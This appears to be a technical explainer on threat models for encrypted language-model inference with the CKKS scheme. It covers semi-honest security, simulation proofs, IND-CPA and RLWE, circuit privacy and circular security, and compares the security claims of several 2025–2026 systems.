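# Threat models for encrypted machine-learning inference with CKKS: semi-honest security, IND-CPA and decryption oracles

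## How a server runs a model on data encrypted with CKKS

Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the secret key compute on encrypted data. The data's owner encrypts it, another party does arithmetic on the ciphertexts, and the holder of the secret key decrypts the result. Craig Gentry gave the first plausible construction in 2009, and later refinements made it practical enough to use from ordinary statistical software. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) briefly traces these refinements.

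In encrypted inference, a client encrypts its input, a server runs a machine-learning model on the ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the answer. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who wants a language model to summarise a patient's history without showing that history to the model's provider. The clinician has other options. Running the model locally requires the weights and the hardware. Secure enclaves, which are protected regions of a processor, require trust in the chip. Multi-party computation splits the work among several parties, who must exchange a great deal of data. The paper describes homomorphic encryption as needing no trust in the server, but that claim depends heavily on what one assumes the server might do.

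Most encrypted inference uses CKKS, a scheme named after its four inventors. *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. CKKS computes on real numbers, and its results decrypt to a close approximation of the right answer. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), counts 20 CKKS-based frameworks that run language models of up to eight billion parameters. Cryptographers have known since 2020 that someone can sometimes recover the secret key just by seeing decrypted CKKS results. Whether that matters for machine learning depends on who holds the keys and who sees the results.

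### One query from key generation to decryption

Themis, a system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, has the usual arrangement. They built it to run Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on encrypted prompts.

The client first generates a secret key, which is a polynomial with small coefficients, and uses it to make a set of evaluation keys. It keeps the secret key and sends the server the evaluation keys, which are public key material that lets the server multiply, rotate and refresh ciphertexts. Narasimhan explains that the evaluation keys do not let the server decrypt. They are also large. In a system that Kanpak and Unat (2026) describe in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, they fill 49.63 GiB of GPU memory.

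Next the client splits its prompt into tokens, looks up each token's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents it), and encrypts these vectors. Existing systems generally leave this work to the client, according to Lim and colleagues, so the client needs a copy of the embedding table but not the rest of the model.

The server holds the model weights in plaintext, so it applies a layer's weights by multiplying encrypted vectors by ordinary numbers. The attention step, which relates each token to the others, is harder because both factors come from the prompt, so the server has to multiply one ciphertext by another. CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers inside a ciphertext to different positions. A language model also needs exponentials, divisions and square roots, which the server approximates with polynomials. A common approximation of e^x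 is (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k) with k equal to 7 or 8, which the server can compute by squaring 1 + x/2^k seven or eight times.

When the last layer finishes, the server sends the encrypted result to the client, which decrypts it with the secret key. The server never holds the prompt, any intermediate value or the answer in readable form.

| | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Generates and keeps it | Never receives it |
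| Evaluation keys | Generates them | Holds and uses them |
| Prompt | Reads it | Holds a ciphertext |
| Model weights | Needs only the embedding table | Holds them in plaintext |
| Intermediate values | Does not see them | Holds ciphertexts |
| Result | Decrypts and reads it | Holds a ciphertext |

Text generation complicates the last step, because a language model produces one token at a time and each token becomes part of the next input. In the simplest design, the client decrypts the model's scores, picks a token, encrypts its embedding and sends that back to the server. Kanpak and Unat calculate that generating 16 tokens this way with GPT-2 small, an early and modest language model, would keep the client online for 4.72 hours. Their own system picks each token under encryption and feeds it back on the server, so the client sends one prompt and receives nothing until the end. In the first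 design, unlike the second, the server sees the client respond after every decryption.

Homomorphic encryption allows someone other than the data's owner to decrypt. Narasimhan describes hospitals and similar sites that send encrypted summaries to an aggregator. In one version, the aggregator holds the secret key and could decrypt any single site's contribution. In another, each party holds a share of the key, and decryption requires every share.

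### How CKKS encodes and hides a number

CKKS first turns numbers into a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. It takes up to N/2 numbers, where N is the ring degree and sets the length of the polynomials, and finds the polynomial that has those numbers as its values at N/2 fixed points. It then multiplies the polynomial by a scaling factor, Δ, and rounds each coefficient to the nearest integer. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives 2^16, or 65,536, as the typical ring degree, so one ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation acts on all the numbers at once.

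Encryption then hides the encoded message, m, behind a noisy product with the secret key, s. The client draws a random polynomial a and a small random polynomial e, the noise. It computes

b = −a·s + m + e (mod q)

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by a large number q, the modulus. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Anyone who knows s can add a·s to b, and the two products cancel:

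b + a·s = m + e (mod q)

The pair looks random to everyone else, provided that ring learning with errors is a hard problem. Without the noise, an attacker could find the secret by ordinary linear algebra, as OpenMined's tutorial *CKKS explained, Part 3* points out for a simpler version of the scheme.

A toy version with single integers in place of polynomials shows the arithmetic. Let Δ be 1,000, q be 100,000,000 and the secret s be 7. Real secrets have tens of thousands of coefficients, so nobody can guess them. To encrypt 1.250, the client multiplies it by Δ to get 1250 and adds a random noise of 3 to get 1253. It then draws a random number a, here 31,415,926, and computes b = 1253 − a·s modulo q. Since a·s is 19,911,482 modulo q, b is 80,089,771. The server receives a and b, neither of which resembles 1250. To decrypt, the client adds a·s to b modulo q, which gives 1253, and divides by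 Δ to get 1.253.

The error is large here because the scaling factor is small. One benchmark in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Δ of 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. At that scale, a noise of 3 would change the answer by less than three trillionths. Noise in real ciphertexts is larger than 3, and it grows as the server computes. Adding two ciphertexts adds their noises along with their messages.

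### Exact and approximate decryption

BFV, BGV and TFHE are exact schemes, so their decryption is meant to return the precise message. They also rely on noise, but they round it away. Li and Micciancio (2021) explain in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that such schemes usually multiply the message by a factor B, which is more than twice the size of the noise. Decryption then removes the mask and rounds to the nearest multiple of B. If B is 10, the message 1250 becomes 12,500, the noise makes it 12,503, and rounding restores 12,500, which the client reads as 1.250. In OpenMined's example, encrypting 2 and 3, adding them and decrypting the result gives 5 with BFV but might give 4.99 or 5.01 with CKKS.

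Rounding needs space between the possible messages. The noise grows with every operation, so B must be large enough at the outset for rounding to still work at the end. According to Li and Micciancio, the required B is typically exponential, or worse, in the depth of the computation, which is the number of successive multiplications. The server can instead reduce the noise during the computation, but this takes a lot of computing time.

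Cheon and colleagues avoided this overhead by accepting approximate results. Measurements contain errors, and computers already round real numbers to a fixed number of digits. If the encryption noise affects only digits too small to matter, an application can treat it as another rounding error. Their scheme loses at most one bit more precision than the same calculation in unencrypted floating-point arithmetic, and the length of its modulus grows only linearly with the depth of the calculation.

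The drawback is that the client's 1.253 still contains the noise. Someone who sees that number and knows the true answer was 1.250 can work out that the noise was 3. Li and Micciancio used this kind of information to recover secret keys.

Machine learning tolerates the small errors that CKKS introduces. A model's weights are already approximate, and small disturbances in the middle of a network rarely change the output. Fan and colleagues set the errors of their polynomial approximations at 2^−12, about 0.00024, because Park and colleagues had found in plaintext simulations that errors of that size did not worsen perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. After a full encrypted pass through Llama 3 8B, You and colleagues decrypted the final internal state and found a relative error of 0.00035. Al Badawi and colleagues report that faithful CKKS approximations keep accuracy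 high on downstream tasks, for models ranging from very small ones to Llama 3 8B.

Even when average accuracy is good, individual tokens can be wrong. Kanpak and Unat ran a small model called nanoGPT on encrypted prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens and compared each output with the unencrypted model's. All matched except at length 48, where the first token differed. A model picks the token with the highest score, so a tiny error can change the choice when the top two scores are nearly tied. The test used random weights, so it is informative about the arithmetic but much less informative about how often a trained model would produce a wrong token.

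### Levels and bootstrapping

Multiplication uses up the modulus. In the toy example, the server might multiply the client's ciphertext by a weight of 2.000, scaled to 2,000. The ciphertext then hides 1253 × 2,000, or 2,506,000, and its scale rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. To restore the scale, the server divides both the ciphertext and the modulus by 1,000, an operation called rescaling. That leaves 2506 under a modulus of 100,000, and the client would read 2.506, although the true product is 2.500.

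A second multiplication by 2,000 would give 5,012,000. The modulus is now only 100,000, so decryption would return the remainder, 12,000, instead of the correct answer. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications it can still undergo. The toy ciphertext started at level one and is now at level zero.

Real parameters allow more levels, but a language model needs far more multiplications in sequence than any practical modulus allows. The server therefore interrupts the computation for bootstrapping, an operation that restores a ciphertext's levels so that computation can continue. In CKKS, bootstrapping also adds a small error. Kanpak and Unat get 13 usable levels from each bootstrap, which takes 368.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Even after heavy optimisation, each token they generate from GPT-2 small needs 1,072 bootstraps. At that speed, bootstrapping takes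 about 395 of the 544 seconds needed for each token.

Faster software includes a compiler by You et al. that spreads CKKS programs over several GPUs. In their tests, which used different parameters, a bootstrap took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100. Processing a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B, before generating any reply, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Al Badawi et al. estimate that encrypted inference is roughly 10,000 times slower than plaintext inference, and they judge it currently impractical for many uses where a person is waiting.

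### What a threat model specifies

A claim that such a system is private means little without a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker sees and may do, and what the system is supposed to protect.

In the threat model that Fan and colleagues give for Themis, the attacker is the server. It sees the encrypted prompt, the evaluation keys, every intermediate ciphertext and all public information. It is semi-honest, or in their words honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn the client's input. The prompt and everything the model computes from it are protected. The prompt's length, the running time and the weights are public, so the server may learn that a client sent 128 tokens without learning what they were.

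Fan and colleagues exclude from their threat model servers that deviate from the protocol, denial of service, leakage from memory access patterns, and side channels, which are clues from the machine's physical behaviour, such as its timing. They also do not try to keep the weights secret. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on filtering harmful prompts under encryption, notes that some secure-inference frameworks also treat the client as a curious party, because they aim to protect a proprietary model from its users. Encryption alone would not provide that protection. As Narasimhan observes, whoever receives the decrypted output sees it by design, and a party that chooses its queries carefully can often work out the underlying function from the answers.

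Cryptographers divide attackers into passive and active. Li and Micciancio let a passive attacker know or even choose the messages that honest parties encrypt, choose the computation, and read every ciphertext, but not alter a ciphertext, insert its own or change the final result. An active attacker may also do those last three things. A server that ran a cheaper model than the one it advertised would be an active attacker, and the client would have no easy way to notice, since the substituted result would also decrypt to numbers. Narasimhan acknowledges the same gap in his own software, where a participant can submit a well-formed ciphertext that does not contain its real contribution without causing an error.

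Passive attackers can differ in what they see. The server in Fan and colleagues' model sees ciphertexts but never decrypted results, while the passive attacker in Li and Micciancio's model sees both. With an exact scheme, the decrypted results give no new information to an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation, because it can work them out itself, but with CKKS they also reveal the noise.

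## What the semi-honest model assumes about client and server

A semi-honest party learns only from what it sees. In encrypted inference, the server sees gigabytes of ciphertexts and keys from the client, and the client sees a prediction that depends on the server's weights. To decide whether either party has learned too much, cryptographers ask whether it could have generated everything it saw from its own input and output alone.

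### Security by simulation

A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and every message it receives. A protocol is secure against a semi-honest party if an efficient program, the simulator, can imitate that view from the party's input and output alone. Bar-Ilan University's lecture slides *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2011) define simulation this way. The party could run the simulator itself, so if it cannot tell the imitation from the real messages, it learns nothing from those messages beyond its input and output.

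Let x be the client's input, θ the server's weights and f(x, θ) the prediction. The two requirements, for every x and θ, are

Sim_C(x, f(x, θ)) ≈ View_C(x, θ)

Sim_S(θ) ≈ View_S(x, θ)

where ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart noticeably better than by guessing. The server's simulator gets only the weights, because the server should receive no output. Stony Brook University's *Invoking Semi-Honest 2PC Simulators* gives the general definition for two parties. It also attaches the function's outputs to the simulated view, so a simulator cannot succeed with a view that contradicts the results.

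The output itself may reveal a lot about the model. If the model is a linear formula with ten weights, ten well-chosen queries determine all of them. The protocol still meets the semi-honest definition, because the client's simulator receives the same ten predictions.

Real protocols have many steps, and simulation lets designers prove each step secure separately. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a model's linear layers under CKKS and its other functions by multi-party computation. Its security proof gives each step its own simulator, then replaces the real messages with simulated ones, step by step. The whole series of replacements is undetectable as long as each one is.

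As written, their proof gives the client's prediction to the simulator for either party. The server's simulator should not receive it, because a protocol that leaked the prediction to the server would then pass the same test. A later paper by the same team, *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is stricter and specifies that the client receives the prediction and the server receives ⊥, the symbol for no output.

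### What the server sees

The server computes the intermediate ciphertexts itself, so they give it no information beyond the rest of its view. A simulator therefore only has to imitate the encrypted prompt and the evaluation keys that the client sends.

*General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a simulator that replaces each ciphertext from the client with a fresh encryption of zero of the same dimensions and level. The simulation works if nobody without the secret key can tell an encryption of zero from an encryption of a prompt, which IND-CPA security guarantees.

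The evaluation keys include encryptions of the secret key under that same key, and IND-CPA alone does not cover messages that depend on the key. Kanpak and Unat therefore also assume circular security, meaning that publishing these keys is safe, and note that every deployment with bootstrapping makes the same assumption.

The simulator must also send the right number of ciphertexts, so it needs the relevant sizes as input. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the model's dimensions, the prompt length and the number of tokens to generate fix the sequence of operations before the run. The server learns how many tokens the client requested, but that number does not depend on the model's output. A service that stopped whenever the model finished its answer would reveal the answer's length. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running encrypted models on several GPUs, includes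 the number of generated tokens in the metadata it does not hide.

### What the client sees

The client knows its input, its secret key and the randomness it used to encrypt. It then receives a ciphertext and decrypts it. In the simplest protocols, it receives nothing else. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating text with Llama 3 8B, the client encrypts once at the beginning and decrypts once at the end.

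Other protocols reveal much more to the client. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes encrypted inference on a model with 12 transformer blocks. Whenever the server reaches an inverse square root, a softmax or a GELU (a common activation function), it sends the encrypted values to the client. The client decrypts them, computes the function in ordinary double precision and returns a fresh encryption. This avoids approximating the functions by polynomials, and the fresh ciphertexts keep the encrypted computation shallow.

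The client in that protocol reads the model's intermediate values during every query. This doesn't harm the provider because the weights are already public and the client could compute the same values from its own input. If the weights were secret, a simulator that had only the final prediction could not reproduce the intermediate values. EncFormer also involves the client in the middle of the computation, but the client decrypts only values hidden by one-time random masks, so Zhu and colleagues can simulate those messages without the weights.

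### What the model takes for granted

The definition compares a real run with a fixed function of fixed inputs. The Bar-Ilan slides point out that the inputs are well defined because the parties follow the protocol. If the server could switch to different weights halfway through, f(x, θ) would have no single θ. The semi-honest model assumes that the server does not do this.

The semi-honest model also assumes well-formed ciphertexts. The client generates its keys and encrypts its data with the prescribed algorithms, and the server returns the ciphertext that the machine-learning model produced. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (Li, Wu and Miao, 2026), whose system runs small classifiers under CKKS, expressly claims no robustness against malformed ciphertexts.

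The client and its software must both keep the secret key from leaving the client. Jayashankar and colleagues first describe the confidentality of homomorphic encryption as requiring no trust in hardware or software, but their threat model limits this claim to the server's hardware and software. If a provider supplies the encryption app, its users have to trust that app with the secret key.

Finally, the model assumes that the parties do not pool what they know. This hardly matters with one client and one server, since a client that wants to help the server can tell it the prompt. It matters more when several users share a key, because the server can then read everyone's data if just one of them colludes. It also matters when a third party takes part. Yu and colleagues observe that some multi-party systems depend on a third party that does not collude, and give this as a reason to prefer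 homomorphic encryption alone. For FESC, Zhu and colleagues assume one static corruption without collusion, meaning that the attacker controls either the client or the server and chooses which before the run begins.

### Threat-model statements from 2025 and 2026

Published systems share many of these assumptions but offer different guarantees. *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) presents a framework for image classifiers that takes 403 seconds to classify one small image with the ResNet-20 network on a consumer processor. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) extends it to batches of up to 512 images and reduces the average time to 8.86 seconds per image. The table compares their statements with those of Themis and the systems above.

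| System | Semi-honest party | What it aims to protect | What it leaves out or treats as public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHEON, Njungle and colleagues | Client and server | Client's data | Active attacks, side channels, denial of service, encryption of the weights |
| Batched FHEON, Njungle and colleagues | Server; the client is honest | Client's data; also says that the client does not see proprietary weights | Deviation from the protocol, side channels, denial of service |
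| Cerium, Jayashankar and colleagues | Client and server | Query and all values derived from it | Input size, number of generated tokens, architecture and other metadata; model stealing; integrity |
| Cachemir, Yu and colleagues | Client and server | Client's input and server's weights | No exclusions listed |
| EncFormer, Zhu and colleagues | Client and server | Client's input and server's model, beyond the prediction | Architecture |
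| FESC, Zhu and colleagues | Client or server, without collusion | Client's input and server's weights, beyond the prediction | Architecture, input length, message sizes, timing of a fixed schedule, whether the run aborts |
| Themis, Fan and colleagues | Server | Prompt and all values derived from it | Weights, prompt length, running time; malicious servers, side channels, access patterns, denial of service |
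| Quadratic replacement, Li and colleagues | Standard semi-honest setting | Client's input or features | Secrecy of the model from the client, malicious parties, side channels, malformed ciphertexts |

Assuming a semi-honest client matters little unless the system is supposed to keep something secret from the client. Cerium and FHEON are both supposed to, but neither protects the weights cryptographically. Jayashankar and colleagues place model stealing out of scope because the client receives the model's outputs anyway.

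Leaving something out of scope is also weaker than listing it as permitted leakage. The FESC theorem allows the server to learn the timing that follows from a fixed public schedule, so a system whose timing also varied with the prompt would violate the theorem. The same variation would not contradict a statement that excludes side channels, because that statement does not cover timing.

Side channels threaten the prompt less at the server than on the client's device. Measuring the server's timing or power use reveals information about computations on ciphertexts that the server already sees in full, though it could also reveal secret weights to an outsider. On the client's device, such measurements could reveal the key and the readable prompt.

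### Hiding the weights from the client

Anyone can download Llama 3 8B, so a provider that serves the original model has no weights to hide. A company with a proprietary model does have weights to hide, but IND-CPA security, the usual claim for CKKS, does not protect them from the client. In the IND-CPA test, the attacker has the public key and must tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. The client also has the secret key and can decrypt, so IND-CPA does not limit what the client learns from the ciphertext the server returns.

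Kluczniak and Santato warn in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* that the ciphertext the server returns may leak the server's computation completely. A scheme prevents this if it has circuit privacy, which means the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the function the server computed except the function's output. "Circuit" here means the function written as additions and multiplications.

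Gentry's original definition of circuit privacy also uses a simulator, which gets the public key and the exact output and must produce a ciphertext that is statistically indistinguishable from the one the server would return. Kluczniak and Santato explain that this definition does not suit CKKS because the real ciphertext decrypts to an approximation of the output, with an error that depends on how the server computed it. The magnitude of the error alone can reveal the size or layout of the computation.

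In the toy example from the previous section, the client encrypted 1.250 with a noise of 3, so the ciphertext hides 1253. Suppose the server either doubles the number or adds 1.250 to it. Both functions should give 2.500, but doubling also doubles the noise, so the client decrypts 2506, while adding leaves the noise at 3, so the client decrypts 2503. Since the client knows its own noise, it can tell which function the server used.

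In IND-CFA, Kluczniak and Santato's replacement definition, the attacker receives the randomness used to generate the keys and ciphertexts, so it can work out the secret key. It picks messages and two functions whose exact outputs on those messages are equal. The server evaluates one of the functions, and the attacker tries to tell which. The keys and ciphertexts are still generated honestly, so the definition covers a curious client but not one that sends malformed ciphertexts.

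To pass the test, the server adds a fresh encryption of zero before it replies, which re-randomises the ciphertext, and then enough Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to hide the noise from the computation. In the toy example, it could add a random whole number between −3,000 and 3,000. The client could then be certain which function the server had computed in only about one run in 2,000. But the answer could be wrong by as much as 3.0 when the right answer is 2.5, so the server would need a much larger scaling factor to keep the result useful.

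Real security levels demand far more noise than this. For a security level of λ bits and a ring dimension of n, the number of bits of precision lost is

λ/2 + 3 + log₂(T_max) + log₂(√n)

where T_max is the largest noise that any function in the permitted class could leave. With λ = 128 and n = 32,768, the other three terms already come to 74.5 bits. Kluczniak and Santato calculate 85.5 bits of added noise for a model of depth one and width one, and 127.5 bits for depth three and width 256. A language model is much deeper than that. For comparison, the benchmark mentioned earlier uses a scaling factor of 2^40, which noise of this size would overwhelm.

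They also prove that, with Gaussian noise, close to this much is necessary. If the server adds appreciably less, an efficient attacker can tell some pairs of functions apart. Encrypting the model under a second key, which belongs to the server, requires about as much noise, although some cryptographers had believed it would need less. The server must then help with decryption, and the noise has to be added to its contribution. Even with this noise, the client may still learn general features of the computation, such as its depth.

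Several systems designed to hide the weights do not address this in their stated security arguments. Yu and colleagues aim to keep both the input and the weights confidential, and they say that the security of Cachemir reduces to that of CKKS. This argument works for the input but not for the weights, because the client holds the key. Njungle and colleagues write that their batched system lets a provider deploy a proprietary model without exposing it to the client, but this protection depends on their assumption that the client is honest and does not try to infer anything beyond the result.

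EncFormer and FESC are harder to judge. EncFormer masks the values that the client decrypts in the middle of a run, but for the CKKS steps its proof relies on semantic security (essentially IND-CPA) against both parties. Semantic security protects against the server but not against the client, who can decrypt. FESC's theorem likewise assumes semantic security for CKKS and simulation security for the multi-party and conversion steps, but it does not assume circuit privacy. If the client receives the final prediction as an ordinary CKKS ciphertext, without a mask or added noise, these assumptions do not show that the weights are safe. The linear-layer paper treats CKKS error as a matter of correctness and precision and does not rely on it for privacy. That is prudent, but it leaves open whether the error could leak information.

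A failure of circuit privacy can leak information about the provider's model, but it does not endanger the client's prompt. Themis, Cerium and the system of Li and colleagues do not guarantee circuit privacy. Even if it were perfect, a client could still learn about the model from its predictions, so a provider with valuable weights would still have to limit or monitor queries.

### Why designers accept the model, and where it falls short

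The semi-honest model suits a provider that intends to run the service it advertises. A company with customers and a reputation has reasons not to tamper with results, and auditors can inspect the software it deploys. Audits are less effective against someone who only reads data. An employee may browse the logs, a thief may copy a disk, or a court may order the company to hand over its records. All of them collect information without changing the computation, as a semi-honest attacker does. They would obtain only ciphertexts if the server held nothing else.

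The other reason for assuming a semi-honest server is that encrypted inference is already demanding, and proving each operation correct would add more work. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory needed for encrypted inference with Llama 3 8B at 112 terabytes before compression, and their optimised system takes 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first token.

These are good reasons to design for semi-honest servers first, but weaker reasons to believe that a particular server is semi-honest, especially once an intruder can change its software, in which case the proof gives no guarantee.

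The guarantee also covers only the computation that runs under encryption. In some of their experiments, Li and colleagues use a large public model to turn an image or a text into a list of features, and they run only a small classifier on those features under encryption. They point out that the raw image or text stays private only if the client extracts the features on its own device rather than sending the raw input to the server.

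The proof also does not cover what the client does with its answer afterwards. The server is supposed to receive no output, so its simulator never has to imitate a decrypted result. If the client publishes the result or sends it back, the server sees a value that the simulation did not include, and with CKKS that value contains noise. Kanpak and Unat explicitly state the condition that the client returns no decryption result to the server. None of the eight threat-model statements in the table includes it.

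## Why CKKS ciphertexts are believed to hide their contents

The simulation of the server's view relies on IND-CPA security (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). CKKS provides this security if the ring learning with errors (RLWE) problem is hard. The basic proof doesn't cover the evaluation keys, which need a separate assumption.

### The IND-CPA game

IND-CPA is a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the honest client. Li and Micciancio set it out for homomorphic schemes in four steps:

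1. The challenger generates all the keys and gives the attacker everything except the secret key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages, x₀ and x₁.
3. The challenger encrypts one of them, x_b, where b is 0 or 1, and sends the attacker the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses b.

The attacker's advantage measures how much its guess depends on the message inside the ciphertext:

Adv = |Pr(attacker guesses 1 when b = 0) − Pr(attacker guesses 1 when b = 1)|

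An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0. One who guesses 1 with probability 0.75 when b is 1, and with probability 0.25 when b is 0, has an advantage of 0.5. A scheme is IND-CPA secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key length.

The attacker gets to choose both messages because a real server can know a great deal about a prompt. Suppose the server knows a clinician's note word for word, except for whether the patient has diabetes. It could then choose the two versions of the note as x₀ and x₁. If it still cannot win, the ciphertext does not reveal the diagnosis.

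The attacker can also use the public key to encrypt messages of its own. Encryption therefore has to be random, so that the same message doesn't always produce the same ciphertext. Otherwise the attacker could encrypt x₀, compare the result with the challenge and win every time. The attacker never sees a decrypted result in this game, and that omission can matter for CKKS.

### The RLWE assumption

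In CKKS the ring degree N is a power of two. The scheme treats X^N as −1, so any terms of degree N or higher in a product of two polynomials wrap around to lower degrees with their signs reversed.

To make RLWE samples, someone draws a small secret polynomial s and keeps it fixed. For each sample they draw a uniformly random polynomial a and a small noise polynomial e, and publish the pair

(a, a·s + e) (mod q)

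The decisional RLWE assumption is that no efficient program can distinguish a list of such pairs from a list of pairs in which both polynomials are uniformly random. It is called "decisional" because the program only has to distinguish the two lists. A program that found s could do this by subtracting a·s from the second polynomial in each pair and checking whether the result is small.

### The proof, one game at a time

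The proof uses the public-key version of encryption, in which the sender does not need the secret key. The client publishes a pair (a, b), where b = −a·s + e. The minus sign makes no difference to the assumption. To encrypt a message m, the sender draws a small random polynomial u and fresh noise e₀ and e₁, and computes

a′ = u·a + e₀

b′ = u·b + e₁ + m

The client decrypts by computing b′ + a′·s. The large terms cancel, leaving m + u·e + e₁ + s·e₀, which is the message plus a small error.

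The proof turns the game in which the challenger encrypts x₀ into the game in which it encrypts x₁ through a series of small changes. If the attacker cannot detect any single change, it cannot tell the first game from the last. These games leave out evaluation keys for now.

| Game | Public key | Ciphertext | Reason the attacker cannot notice the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | Encryption of x₀ | Starting point |
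| 1 | Random pair | x₀ encrypted with that pair | RLWE with secret s |
| 2 | Random pair | Random pair | RLWE with secret u |
| 3 | Random pair | x₁ encrypted with that pair | RLWE with secret u |
| 4 | Real | Encryption of x₁ | RLWE with secret s |

If an attacker guessed 1 noticeably more often in one of games 0 and 1 than in the other, anyone could use that attacker to break the RLWE assumption. Given a pair that is either an RLWE sample or random, they would present it to the attacker as the public key, encrypt x₀ with it and look at the guess. An RLWE sample would put the attacker in game 0 and a random pair would put it in game 1, so its guesses would reveal which kind of pair it was. The test doesn't need s because nobody in the game asks for a decryption, so the attacker also has no way to find out that game 1 has no secret key.

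Once a and b are both random, u·a + e₀ and u·b + e₁ are two RLWE samples with u as the secret. Under the RLWE assumption, the challenger can therefore replace them with random polynomials r₀ and r₁, and the ciphertext becomes (r₀, r₁ + x₀). Adding a fixed message to a uniformly random polynomial gives another uniformly random polynomial. With the toy modulus of 100,000,000, a random number plus 1250, or plus any other fixed number, is equally likely to be any of the hundred million possible values. The ciphertext in game 2 therefore contains no information about the message, so the challenger can replace x₀ with x₁. Games 3 and 4 then undo the two replacements.

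If ε_s and ε_u are the largest advantages that an efficient program can have against RLWE with secrets s and u, the four changes add up to

Adv ≤ 2ε_s + 2ε_u

Security depends on the secret u as much as on s. Li and Micciancio choose u with coefficients of 0 and 1, so the proof for their version assumes that RLWE is hard even for secrets that small.

### Evaluation keys and circular security

A server that only added ciphertexts would need no evaluation keys, and the proof would be complete. Multiplication is harder. Suppose two ciphertexts decrypt as b₁ + a₁·s and b₂ + a₂·s. Their product is

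b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)·s + a₁a₂·s²

The server can compute all the coefficients, but the result has three parts, and decrypting it requires s². Further multiplications would add higher powers of s. To prevent this, the client publishes a relinearisation key, which is an encryption under s of s² multiplied by a large public number p. The server uses this key to turn the product back into an ordinary two-part ciphertext. Rotation causes a similar problem, because moving the numbers in a ciphertext also rearranges the coefficients of the secret that decrypts it. Each rotation key is an encryption of a rearranged secret under the original one.

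These keys invalidate the step from game 0 to game 1, because the person running the test must now give the attacker an encryption of s² without knowing s.

This problem can be avoided for s itself, because anyone can make a valid encryption of p·s from the public key without knowing s. Adding p to the first half of the public key gives (a + p, b), which decrypts to b + (a + p)·s = p·s + e. This method does not work for s² or the rearranged secrets. According to Kanpak and Unat, there is no known reduction from decisional RLWE to the security of CKKS with these keys published.

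Cryptographers therefore have to assume circular security as well. IND-CPA does not imply it. For example, a designer could modify any IND-CPA-secure scheme so that its encryption algorithm tests whether the message is the secret key and, if so, outputs the message unencrypted. This change does not help an attacker in the IND-CPA game, who does not know the secret key and so cannot submit it as a message. But an owner who encrypted the key under itself would reveal it.

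CKKS was not designed to fail in this way, and no known attack exploits the circularity of its evaluation keys. Most designers accept the circular-security assumption. A client could avoid it by drawing a new secret for every level and encrypting functions of each secret only under the next one, but that would multiply key material that already runs to tens of gigabytes. Bootstrapping also sends ciphertexts back to the top level, so a long computation would need either a new chain of keys or a loop, which would make the keys circular again.

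### From one ciphertext to a complete encrypted run

For their language-model system, Kanpak and Unat assume that every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage in the IND-CPA game for CKKS, even when the challenger gives the attacker exactly the evaluation keys that a run requires. The rest of their theorem follows from this assumption.

The prompt may fill several ciphertexts, say c of them. Their simulator generates new keys of its own and encrypts zero c times.

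To compare this imitation with the real view, they replace the prompt's ciphertexts with encryptions of zero one at a time. Consider the moment when the third of five ciphertexts changes. An attacker playing the IND-CPA game submits the third piece of the prompt and zero as its two messages, and receives an encryption of one of them. It makes the other four ciphertexts itself with the public key, two containing zero and two containing the rest of the prompt. If anyone could notice the third replacement, this attacker would win the game. Adding up all c replacements gives

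|Pr(D = 1 on the real view) − Pr(D = 1 on the simulated view)| ≤ c · Adv(t + c·t_enc)

where D is any program that tries to tell the views apart in time t, t_enc is the time needed to encrypt one ciphertext, and Adv is the largest advantage that an attacker with the stated running time can have in their game.

The factor c weakens the bound only slightly. Their parameters include a layout with 32 token positions per ciphertext. A run that reserved room for 1,024 positions would use 32 ciphertexts, so the bound would be 32 times weaker than for one ciphertext, a loss of five bits of security. Unused positions contain encrypted zeros, and the server already knows the prompt's length, so this padding reveals nothing new.

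The intermediate ciphertexts do not increase the bound, however long the run is, because D can compute each of them itself from the encrypted prompt and the keys.

This argument requires a program that never decrypts and never chooses its next step based on a hidden value. Kanpak and Unat therefore do not stop the run at the model's end-of-text token, because testing for it would require a decryption, and the client cuts off the surplus tokens afterwards. Their measurement program held the secret key in the same process as the encrypted model so that they could check intermediate values. The theorem applies to that program only with the checks removed, and anyone deploying the system would have to make sure they were gone.

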